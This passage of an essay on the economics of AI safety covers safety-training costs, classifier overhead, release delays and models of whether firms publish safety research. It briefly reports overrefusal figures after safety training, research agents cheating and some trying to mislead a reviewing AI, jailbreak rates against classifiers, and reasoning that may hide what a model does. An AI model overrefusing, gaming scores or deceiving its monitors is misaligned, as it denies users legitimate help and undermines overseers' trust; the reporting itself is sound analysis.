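The method also worked on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, while its score for reasoning safely about dangerous requests rose from 38% to 73%.

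Some losses don't show up in the averages. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on one programming test dropped from 39.8% to 33.7%, which would worry a company that earns much of its money from programmers. Wrongful refusals are a bigger problem. On harmless requests chosen because they resemble dangerous ones, the refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 22.3%, and it reached 47.7% when the researchers left out the training meant to prevent this. Ordinary users seldom write such requests, but a chemist or a security engineer may write them every day.

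Research into safety training reduced the published losses from between 7 and 31 points in March 2025 to about one point in November 2026. The size of the improvement is approximate because the models and tests differ.

### The running cost of safeguards

A safeguard can make a model more expensive to run without changing the model itself. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations and block help with weapons such as nerve agents. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and caused refusals in another 0.38% of conversations, about 19 in a sample of 5,000.

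The 2025 paper called this overhead moderate, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, wrote that it had limited the system's practical use. The old system checked questions and answers separately, so an attacker could ask the model to answer in code words that looked innocent without the question. Their first replacement was a classifier that read the two together, which caught more attacks but used 50% more compute.

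They then put a classifier that needs less computation in front, which passed only about a tenth of conversations to the more demanding one. Finally, they added linear probes, an idea that builds on interpretability research. A probe applies a simple formula to numbers the model has already calculated while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation.

| System | Extra computing power | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts |
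|---|---|---|
| First version | 23.7% | 1.9 |
| One classifier for question and answer | about 36% | 0.9 |
| Cheaper classifier in front | about 7% | 0.9 |
| Probes added | about 1% | 0.5 |

The two middle figures for computing power follow from the ratios that Cunningham and colleagues give. The last figure for weaknesses is uncertain because it rests on only one weakness found in 198,000 attempts. Wrongful refusals also fell, from about 3,800 per million harmless requests under the old system to about 500 (0.05%) under the new one.

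The first classifiers reduce the number of requests a company can serve with a fixed supply of processors by about a fifth, while the new ones reduce it by only 1%. If the company's models cost $100 million a month to run without classifiers, switching from the first classifiers to the new ones would save it about $23 million a month. That would pay for a great deal of safety research, including research with no commercial use.

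However, a new kind of safeguard may at first need as much extra computing power as earlier ones did. OpenAI's monitoring of its own models adds 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, close to what Anthropic's classifiers added at first. The monitoring has to recognise misbehaviour by a model instead of misuse by a customer, so the same shortcuts may not work. Safeguards can also burden a few customers heavily even when the average effect is small. In *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei admitted that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use this to win customers.

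### Testing, and research by AI agents

Once researchers have designed a test for dangerous behaviour, running it on each new model is a routine cost of release. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimated that a good set of tests would cost about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million it took to train Google's Gemini.

Wilson's figure for a complete set of tests is too low for the testing that followed. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's newer classifiers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid safety researchers $150 an hour in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. At that rate, 1,700 hours would cost $255,000, which is more than Wilson's figure. But training has become more expensive too. Wilson cites a forecast that a training run would cost $1 billion by 2027, and $10 million of testing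 would be 1% of that.

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could take over some of the safety research. They chose ten faults that existing tests can measure, such as deception and sycophancy. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model for about half an hour. It then saw its score and tried again. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. For all ten faults, the best method also worked on a test the agents had never seen.

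For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long, at about $4 an hour each, would cost $128, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time. Neither figure includes the cost of the processors for the experiments.

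The comparison favours the agents, which could learn from roughly 150 attempts at each fault, while the researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents also needed supervision, since they cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most of the agents that cheated resubmitted an old method to try for a higher score by chance, but some tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans.

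Another experiment came closer to commercial work. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on a safety test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only those ten faults. Chen and colleagues do not claim that agents can do research whose results are hard to judge.

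Replacing researchers with cheaper AI agents reduces the competitive disadvantage of doing safety research, but by less than the hourly rates imply. If salaries make up a third of a project's cost, replacing people at $150 an hour with agents at $4 saves just under a third of the total. The agents also run far more experiments than people would, on processors that could otherwise help build the next model. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults may appear only after a model has worked for days, and that finding them will take many long runs. They fear that safety could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

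Agents speed up capability research as well. METR estimated, according to WPXI, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. If safety research sped up equally, a company could do as much of it as before with half the resources. But if the company paused development for a month, it would lose twice as much progress as before.

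### Lost time

Anthropic, then a company of about 50 people, finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022. According to TIME, Amodei held it back for more safety tests because he feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race started anyway. TIME says the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, which is plausible, although Claude might not have become as popular as ChatGPT did.

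The damage was more commercial than technical. By March 2024, Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable model available to the public. But in Zou's 2026 survey, Americans who used ChatGPT as their main assistant still outnumbered those who used Claude by eight to one.

In 2026 Anthropic again held back a finished model. It had its first Mythos models in February, but was worried about how well they could find and exploit security flaws. In April it gave access only to selected partners, so that the software industry had time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). It delayed general release until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

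Constantin reports that, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws by October. Anthropic's clear lead over GLM-5.3 in this skill therefore lasted eight months at most, and most customers could not use Mythos for half of that time. The delay came from waiting for a safeguard, and faster research on safeguards would have shortened it.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay before starting pre-training. Part of the time was for alignment, but much of it was for security. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) notes that the company's prospectus had already disclosed a delay to protect a new model's weights from theft. The prospectus warned that safety measures might slow Anthropic's progress against competitors and affect its revenue. Amodei has said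 he will extend the delay if safety has not improved enough by January.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts the prospectus as good evidence of a delay, but objects that nobody outside Anthropic knew the original date, so nobody can check how long the delay is. Its better point is that Anthropic released new models on September 22 and November 9, so customers had not yet gone without anything. The delay will hurt Anthropic later if a rival releases a better model while Anthropic's next one is still in training. Anthropic has also held back some newer models from general release until its misuse classifiers improve, which hurts it immediately.

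### Why six weeks can be both long and short

Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

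Both can be right, because Amodei compares the delay with the gap between companies, while the AI Futures Project estimates how much later AI will become dangerous. A developer that is three months ahead loses almost half its lead in the market if its next model arrives six weeks late. When AI becomes dangerous depends on the progress of research over many models, and Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its staff can still improve their training methods in November and December and use those improvements in the model they start in January. That model will be late, but the ones after it may hardly be delayed.

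A measure that slows research itself has a larger effect. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capability research. If it kept this up while AI was taking over the work of AI researchers, Lifland expects the rule to delay full automation of that work by about two weeks, and AI that could do nearly all office work by about four. The rule has this effect because the wait recurs with every new model and delays researchers' access to the best tools for building the next one. Mathur reports that Anthropic also now checks whether major advances in its training methods are safe and easy to monitor before adopting them, which could slow research in the same way.

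The pre-training delay is thus a poor choice for a company that only wants dangerous AI to arrive later, because it risks six weeks of sales to postpone that arrival by a few days. The delay makes more sense if the company uses it to finish work that it could not do once training had begun, such as protecting the weights from theft, since stolen weights cannot be made secret again.

### The largest cost

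Delay is the biggest drawback of safety work for a frontier developer. In Gan's model, doubling safety research at the expense of capability research made a lab about 18 days late. Anthropic's latest delay is more than twice that long, and customers waited nearly seven times that long for Mythos. The comparison is rough because a late product is not quite the same as late research. But the other drawbacks would have to grow a lot to match months of missed sales. The best classifiers add about 1% to the running cost, and the best safety training lowers ability by about a point and loses some customers who resent its refusals.

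This cost comes from the delay, but research can affect how long a delay lasts. Research on safeguards shortens it, as better classifiers would have done for Mythos, but research that looks for dangers can cause a delay. A developer that spends a fraction of a percent of its training budget testing whether its model can break into computers may find that it has to wait four months to release the model, while a developer that never runs the test has no reason to wait. The price of the test is therefore a bad guide to how much a company can lose by acting on the result. A company that fears delay has commercial reasons to pay for better safeguards, but also a reason to avoid looking too hard for problems it can't yet fix.

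## How publishing safety findings changes the incentives

A better safeguard can save a developer months of delay, but rivals benefit too if they can use the same method. Suppose Anthropic had found a way to make Mythos safe for general release in April instead of June. It would have gained two months of sales that no rival could match if it had kept the method secret. Publishing the method would have helped rivals release their own strongest models sooner, but also made an accident with one of those models less likely. A developer deciding whether to publish has to weigh what it would lose to rivals against what it would gain from a safer industry.

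### Why firms do too little research

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why companies spend too little on research of any kind. Sharing a discovery costs almost nothing, so society gains most if everyone can use it for free. But a firm that gives its discoveries away has little reason to pay for the next one. Keeping them secret preserves the firm's incentive to do research but prevents anyone else from benefiting.

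Selling the findings doesn't solve the problem. Buyers can't tell what a finding is worth until they have seen it, and by then they don't need to pay. The first buyer can also pass the finding on at little cost. Patents help only in part, because using a discovery reveals some of it and staff take knowledge with them when they change employers. In Arrow's example, tests show that a certain metal resists heat. Another inventor who then tries related metals also profits from the discovery, but a patent law that made him pay for the hint would be impossibly complicated.

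Arrow expected the shortage to be worst in basic research, whose results are used mostly in other research. He concluded that governments and other nonprofit bodies would have to pay for much of it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI safety. A firm has to pay for safety research upfront, and the research produces mainly ideas and algorithms, which spill over to other firms more than physical assets do. The paper therefore predicts that competition will produce too little exploratory safety research.

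Economists have estimated how much of the value of corporate research goes to others. A firm's research gives other firms useful knowledge, but it also takes business from competitors. *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) found that among American firms the benefit was larger than the harm, and that society's return on research was at least twice the firm's own. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of society's return to the firm's had risen from about three to about four. These figures cover all kinds of research and development. The ratio may be higher for safety research, because accidents also harm people who aren't customers.

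Companies also seem to respond to how rivals use their research. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) traced which patents cited 800,000 scientific papers by American companies. Companies published more when their own inventions drew on their science, and less when rivals' inventions did. According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), in 1990 patents were equally likely to cite a company's own science and a rival's, but by 2015 citations by rivals were twice as common.

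Apple, Microsoft and 3Com exploited discoveries from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto that Xerox had failed to turn into products. Yet the laser printer, which was closer to Xerox's main business, earned enough to cover the cost of the centre for a time. Arora and colleagues describe this case in a 2020 version of their paper, but they do not claim to have shown cause and effect. They measure research by the number of published papers, so a company that did just as much research but kept more of it secret would appear to have cut back. The difference between doing less research and keeping it secret matters a great deal for AI safety, because nobody outside the company can use research that it hides.

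### How much research rivals do when it spills over

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out how spillovers affect two firms that sell the same product. Each firm first chooses an amount of research *x* and then how much to produce. A unit of research lowers the firm's own cost of making each item by 1 and its rival's by β. When β is 0 the rival learns nothing, and when it is 1 the rival benefits as much as the firm that paid. Research costs γ*x*²/2, so each extra unit is dearer than the last.

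Let *A* be the cost of making an item before any research, *a* the highest price any customer would pay, and *b* the amount by which the price falls for each extra item sold. Firm 1 then sells

[(*a* − *A*) + (2 − β)*x*₁ + (2β − 1)*x*₂] / 3*b*.

The last term is the effect of the rival's research. If β is below one half, the term is negative, and firm 1 loses sales because the research mostly makes its rival cheaper. Above one half, firm 1 learns enough from its rival's work to sell more. Firms that choose research separately ignore their effect on each other. If they chose it jointly to maximise their combined profits, but still competed for customers, they would therefore do less research when β is below one half and more when it is above. Each firm's research is

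(2 − β)(*a* − *A*) / (4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)) when they choose separately, and

(1 + β)(*a* − *A*) / (4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²) when they choose jointly.

With *a* − *A* = 100 and *b*γ = 4, the formulas give these amounts. The last column shows the amount that would be best for the firms and their customers together.

| Spillover β | Firms choose separately | Firms choose jointly | Best for society |
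|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 5.9 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 26.1 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 50.0 |

As spillovers to rivals (β) rise from 0 to 1, firms that choose separately halve their research, while the amount that would be best for society more than triples. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in a correction published under the same title, add that general research spills over more than work on a particular product. A developer that publishes a method in full deliberately raises β, which would usually be a mistake in this model. But the model leaves out that an accident at one company can damage the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident did, so a firm may want its rivals to know how to prevent one.

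### Publish or withhold

The following illustration, which uses invented numbers, adds that benefit. Two firms each decide whether to publish their safety research, and then how much to do. Firm *i* does research *xᵢ* at a cost of *xᵢ*²/2. Its usable knowledge *zᵢ* is its own research plus whatever its rival, firm *j*, publishes. Before the cost of research, it earns

4*zᵢ* − 3*zⱼ* + *s*(*zᵢ* + *zⱼ*).

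A firm thus earns 4 from its own customers for each unit of knowledge it has, and loses 3 for each unit its rival has. Each firm also gains *s* from a safer industry for every unit that either firm can use.

Suppose that *s* is 1. If a firm withholds its research, each unit is worth 4 + 1 = 5 to it. The next unit costs *x*, so the firm stops at 5 units. If it publishes, each unit also reaches the rival, which costs the firm 3 and gives it back 1 in added safety. A unit is then worth only 3, and the firm stops at 3 units. The payoffs, after the cost of research, are:

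| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 2.5 each | A gets 21.5, B gets −5.5 |
| A publishes | A gets −5.5, B gets 21.5 | 13.5 each |

When both publish, each does less research but can use 6 units of knowledge instead of 5, and both are much better off. But whatever B does, A gains 8 by withholding, and the same is true of B. Without an agreement, both withhold and each earns 2.5.

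Even if both firms publish, they do too little research, because neither takes into account how its work benefits the other. If they also decide together how much to do, each does 6 units and earns 18. But either firm can then gain by free riding. If one secretly goes back to 3 units, it earns 22.5 and its partner earns 9.

The choice changes if a safer industry is worth more to the firms. When *s* = 4 and B withholds, A earns 48.5 by publishing and 40 by withholding. If B publishes, A earns 121.5 by publishing and 113 by withholding. Publishing is better in both cases, so neither firm needs a promise from the other before it publishes.

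The turning point follows from what a unit of research is worth to the firm that does it. This is 4 + *s* if the firm withholds it, and 4 + *s* + (*s* − 3), or 1 + 2*s*, if it publishes. A firm whose research is worth *v* a unit does *v* units and gains *v*² − *v*²/2 = *v*²/2 from them. Its choice does not affect how much research its rival does, so it publishes if

1 + 2*s* > 4 + *s*, which means *s* > 3.

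A firm publishes if *s*, the value it gets from the added safety, is more than the 3 it loses for each unit of knowledge its rival gains. The 4 it earns from its own customers doesn't affect this choice, because the firm has its own findings either way. When *s* is between 0 and 3, each firm does better by withholding, even though both would be better off if both published.

The rule also applies to research that customers would never pay for, such as work on dangers that only future models will pose. If this work has no commercial value, the 4 and the 3 both become 0, and a firm publishes whenever *s* is positive. With *s* = 1, each firm does 2 units of research and publishes them, although the two firms together would be best off if each did 4. Secrecy is therefore a bigger problem for safety findings that also help sell products. Firms have little reason to withhold research that only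 prevents harm, but they invest too little in it.

### What a firm needs in order to use a rival's findings

*Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) argues that firms do research partly to learn from others, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that a firm can use everything its rival publishes, however little research it does itself. A company without interpretability researchers, for example, will struggle to apply a published interpretability method to its own models. Economists call the ability to use outside research absorptive capacity. Because firms need it to benefit from their rivals' work, spillovers can lead them to do more research rather than less.

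The illustration can include this effect if each unit of research a firm does lets it use another tenth of what its rival publishes, so that a firm doing 5 units can use half. With *s* = 1, each firm then does about 7.1 units if both publish, compared with 5 if both withhold. The original version gave only 3 units, partly because a firm lost nothing by leaving the work to its rival.

However, absorptive capacity does not solve the problem of secrecy. Each firm earns 11.2 if both publish, but a firm that withholds its findings while its rival publishes earns 16.0. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, also warn that firms may still do less research than would be best for society, even if spillovers lead them to do more.

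A firm also loses less by publishing when its findings are hard to copy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, points out that copying an idea takes time and effort, so a firm may be the only one using its idea for a while after publishing it. In the original illustration with *s* = 1, a firm lost 8 by publishing. If its rival could use only half of the published findings, the firm would lose 4.5. It would still prefer to withhold them, but a smaller reward would be enough to persuade it to publish.

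### Credit, recruits and outside checking

One such reward is the credit that comes with publishing. Bostrom notes that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because they want to build a reputation. He thinks this matters most to the most talented young researchers, who gain the most by showing what they can do. Arora and colleagues mention other benefits that economists have proposed, such as a better reputation with investors, customers and regulators.

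All of these make publishing more attractive. If credit and recruits are worth *b* for each unit a firm publishes, it publishes when *s* + *b* is more than 3. With *s* = 1, *b* must be more than 2, which is half of what a unit earns from the firm's own customers. If the reward instead came from having an open policy, regardless of how much the firm published, it would have to be worth more than 8 in total. As with other responsible practices, the reward probably shrinks once rivals copy the firm.

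Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes. Bostrom argues that developers can deceive themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on abilities. Outside experts should therefore be more useful to safety research than to capability research. They may also be more willing to work on safety for its own sake, though Bostrom adds that a group unusually devoted to safety could lose that focus if it let less careful people take part.

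Outside checking also gives a firm a reason to publish, but a rival benefits from the corrected finding too. In the illustration with *s* = 1, checking would have to make each published unit two thirds more useful before a firm chose to publish. With *s* = 2, an improvement of one fifth is enough. Checking alone is therefore more likely to lead a firm to publish if the firm already gains a good deal from a safer industry.

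Early sharing also helps firms avoid duplicating work. The illustration leaves this out because it simply adds the two firms' research together, but if both study the same problem in secret, some of their work is wasted. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) recommends that government AI safety institutes share unfinished safety research, partly to avoid such duplication. It also warns that without careful review, the institutes could leak capability research.

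### Capability insights that leak

Publishing safety findings can help rivals build more capable models. A safety method may also make a model more capable, as human feedback did, or the paper may describe how the developer trained the model it studied. Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", but only if it does not lead to too much openness about other things.

Leakage makes a firm less willing to publish. Suppose that in the case where *s* is 4, the safety research also improves models, so a unit of knowledge earns its owner 6 instead of 4 and costs the rival 5 instead of 3. Without leakage, each firm did 9 units of research and published them. With it, each does 10 units and keeps them secret, so its usable knowledge falls from 18 units to 10 and its payoff from 121.5 to 40. Each would still earn 121.5 if both published, but either could then gain 9.5 more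 by withholding its research.

When safety research also improves products, firms have a reason to do more of it but also to keep the results to themselves. If training models with human feedback had been worth as much to OpenAI in 2017 as it was in 2022, the company would have had a much stronger reason to keep the method secret.

Bostrom is more concerned about how leaks would affect the race. Suppose a developer can finish the controls on an advanced system only after the rest is working, and this takes another six months. A developer with a year's lead can wait, but one whose rivals are a month behind will lose its lead if it waits. In a close race, a developer could also lose its lead by using a safe system that is much slower than an unsafe one. Leaked findings could therefore harm safety more than the published method helps it, because they help rivals catch up.

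Gan finds instead that if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk that its own research created. The labs would then slow down to the pace that a common rule would set. But Gan admits that real labs publish late and keep some research private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read the findings too.

Bostrom's account better fits a safety paper that also reveals something about capability. The labs would still keep most of their research private and still gain by developing advanced AI first, but the race between them would be closer. The harm from such a disclosure depends partly on whether rivals would soon have made the discovery anyway. Bostrom thought that if advanced AI was far off, most of what developers published in 2017 would have spread by the time it mattered. This is not very reassuring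 when a competitor can use a finding in its next model.

Even a finding that leaks nothing can speed up the race. Suppose the labs in Gan's model learn 25% more from each month of safety research. If they kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they respond by racing faster, as they do when Gan raises their safety share. Capability research rises to 61% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66%. For this and larger improvements, the labs' extra speed cancels 26 to 34% of the gain in safety. If *s* in the illustration shrank by the same proportion, a value of 4 would drop to between 2.6 and 3.0, and the firms would go back to withholding.

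A developer can limit leaks by publishing only part of its work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure that separate the evidence for a safety claim from details that would help someone build a more capable or dangerous system. At one level, the developer publishes a study but removes sensitive prompts, model weights and details of attacks. The paper compares this to drug companies, which publish trial plans and side effects but not how to make the drug. Partial disclosure should work well for test results but less well for a new training method, since a description detailed enough for rivals to make their models safer may also let them make their models more capable.

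### Misuse of the findings

Publishing some safety findings, such as a way to get past a model's safeguards, helps other developers fix the weakness but also shows attackers what to try. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, summarises an argument by Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) that whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more depends on the field. They warned against simply copying the rules for disclosing software flaws. A software company can usually send its users a fix, but an AI developer can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

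The risk of misuse makes withholding more attractive. If each published unit does *m* of harm to the firm through misuse, the firm publishes only when *s* − *m* is more than 3. With *s* = 4, the firm withholds if the harm is greater than 1. As with leaks, a firm can reduce the harm by leaving out the details of an attack or by waiting until other developers have fixed the flaw.

A firm that follows this rule can still make the wrong choice for everyone else, because it counts only the harms and benefits to itself. It may publish an attack that brings it credit, even though criminals will use the attack against other companies' customers. It may also withhold a method that would prevent many accidents, because most of the people the method would protect are not the firm's customers.

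## What developers publish, what they withhold and what rivals use

If companies follow the incentives in the publish-or-withhold example, they will publish safety research that has no commercial value and withhold findings that help sell products. Their records only partly fit this prediction. Some companies have published methods that save their rivals money, and at least one has reported a failure that the victim had not noticed.

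### How many safety papers each company publishes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies and counts their papers on technical safety. The count includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, such as interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities. It excludes capability research, papers on made-up answers and the documents that accompany each new model.

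| Company | 2026, to May | 2025 | 2024 | 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 20 | 11 | 7 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 9 | 12 | 2 | 28 |
| Meta | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At their pace in the first five months of 2026, the companies would publish about 58 papers that year, compared with 41 in 2025 and 40 in 2024. Anthropic would roughly repeat its 2025 total, and DeepMind would reverse its decline. A few papers more or less would change these projections a lot. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, compiled the list up to July 2025 and the institute extended it after that, so they may have judged borderline papers differently.

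Other counts measure safety's share of what a company publishes. *How much of AI labs research is safety*, by Finke, used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by their titles. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. However, a reader pointed out that Finke had missed a separate website where Anthropic posts much of its alignment work. Another objected that labs publish very little of their research on making frontier models more capable. This is a serious flaw in any such measure, because a company that published one safety paper a year and nothing else would score 100%.

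*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities, and found that the companies' work increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release. Few others can fill the gap in research on what goes wrong after release, because the companies hold the records of how people use their models.

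### What the companies say they will share

In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025), a security researcher who left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025, described what Anthropic publishes. He wrote that the company doesn't publish its work on training better models and designing products, which it doesn't regard as research. It does publish safety work, because it thinks safety should not be a competitive advantage. Carlini wrote this before he started the job, after more than 20 hours of conversations with people there, and he admitted that he might have received assurances that others would not get.

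Anthropic has followed this policy at least once when secrecy might have benefited the company. It published the design that made its misuse classifiers much cheaper to run, and a rival with the same problem could use the design.

Anthropic also publishes assessments of its own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an independent review by METR. In a later report, Anthropic removed some passages but showed them to technical staff and planned to show them to some outside reviewers, asking both groups whether the cuts were appropriate. A company can therefore withhold information without being the only judge of what to withhold.

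OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the documents it releases with its models now include tests of how well people can monitor the models' reasoning. In one of these documents, OpenAI admitted that it had accidentally graded some models' written reasoning during training. Such grading can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing. OpenAI said it had fixed the fault and found no clear evidence of damage.

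Meta used to argue that releasing a model's weights made it safer, because more people could inspect it. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. Alibaba has no published safety framework, but it releases the weights of its Qwen models and discloses more than its peers about their tendency to misbehave. DeepSeek also releases copies of its models from partway through training. Outside researchers can study these copies without asking permission, so DeepSeek has helped safety research despite its count of zero safety papers.

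### Google DeepMind's tighter rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's lead. The new rules included tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

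The reported restrictions went beyond trade secrets. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had held back both work showing weaknesses in Google's models and work showing weaknesses in OpenAI's. DeepMind may have withheld the work on OpenAI's models because it feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing the flaws in Google's.

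Publication restrictions seem to have affected safety papers too. Carlini, who believes that research on security flaws should be open by default, wrote that getting such papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. Safety researchers at DeepMind also told Finke that they had more difficulty getting permission to publish.

DeepMind still published nine safety papers in 2025, only two fewer than in 2024, so the rules did not stop this work. But this count is a poor measure of how strict the rules were, because people outside DeepMind would not know about any papers that researchers abandoned. Carlini said he managed to write his papers only by forcing his way through, whatever the rules said. A less stubborn researcher might have given up.

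DeepMind may have lost staff because of the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks the careers of researchers and engineers. In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 people joined DeepMind's research and advanced engineering staff for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the figure had fallen to about two. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the tighter rules.

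The ratio is easy to misread because it depends on how fast a company is growing. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, a company that doubles in size has 11 arrivals for each departure, while one that grows by a tenth has two. Staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including better pay elsewhere, shares in companies that were about to go public, and DeepMind's shift from open-ended science to products. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, which doesn't publish its training research either. Carlini's case is better evidence because he named the publication rules as his reason for leaving, but he is only one person.

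### Methods that rivals have adopted

Developers use safety methods that their rivals publish. In 2023 Meta described how it had trained the chat versions of Llama 2 using learning from human feedback, a method that came from its rivals OpenAI and DeepMind. Meta used more than a million human comparisons, trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and released the weights of the finished chat models for anyone to download.

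Anthropic published another method, constitutional AI, in December 2022. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, and an AI then does much of the comparing that human raters would otherwise do. Two years later, DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, said in its technical report on V3 that it had used this approach for questions whose answers a program could not check. DeepSeek trained V3 on the model's own votes on the quality of answers, and reported that this improved its results in subjective evaluations.

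DeepSeek fits the definition of a free rider on safety research, since it has used a rival's method and has no papers of its own in the institute's count. Companies that release open weights are also close behind the American leaders in capability, so they can quickly use what they borrow. But they contribute to safety research by releasing their models, on which academics run many safety experiments.

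Free access to papers does not make every company equally safe. The institute's grades for current harms cover safety test results, privacy, military use and incident handling. Alibaba and Z.ai both got a C−, just below the C of OpenAI and DeepMind, although Alibaba had published four safety papers and Z.ai none. These grades would make sense if the two companies benefited from other companies' research, but the institute attributes much of their performance to Chinese regulation. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral could read the same papers, but they got a D− and an F.

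Part of the difference may come from the work of applying a method. Rohin Shah, DeepMind's head of AGI safety, told Wiblin that a developer has to produce a single set of weights that meets perhaps a hundred requirements at once. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly upset several of the others, so a company needs its own experts even if the method is free. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, seems to have reached the same conclusion, since Tom's Hardware reports that it has set up an alignment team and is recruiting researchers.

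Companies also copy one another's procedures. In The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, an Anthropic spokesperson says the company was the first lab to publish a framework for reducing catastrophic risks. The 2023 framework committed Anthropic to pause training or delay a release if its models became too capable for its safety procedures. OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and xAI later published their own frameworks. Like Anthropic's, xAI's February 2025 draft included tests for dangerous abilities and thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards.

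Several companies then weakened their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. DeepMind said in its first framework that it would pause development in some circumstances and in its second that it might. It made no such promise in its third. Anthropic had committed to pause regardless of what its competitors did, but gave up that commitment in 2026. Meta replaced an instruction to stop developing a model with one to develop it with protections. Publishing a promise can pressure rivals to match it, but it also lets them see when the company withdraws it.

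### Bad news that helped a rival

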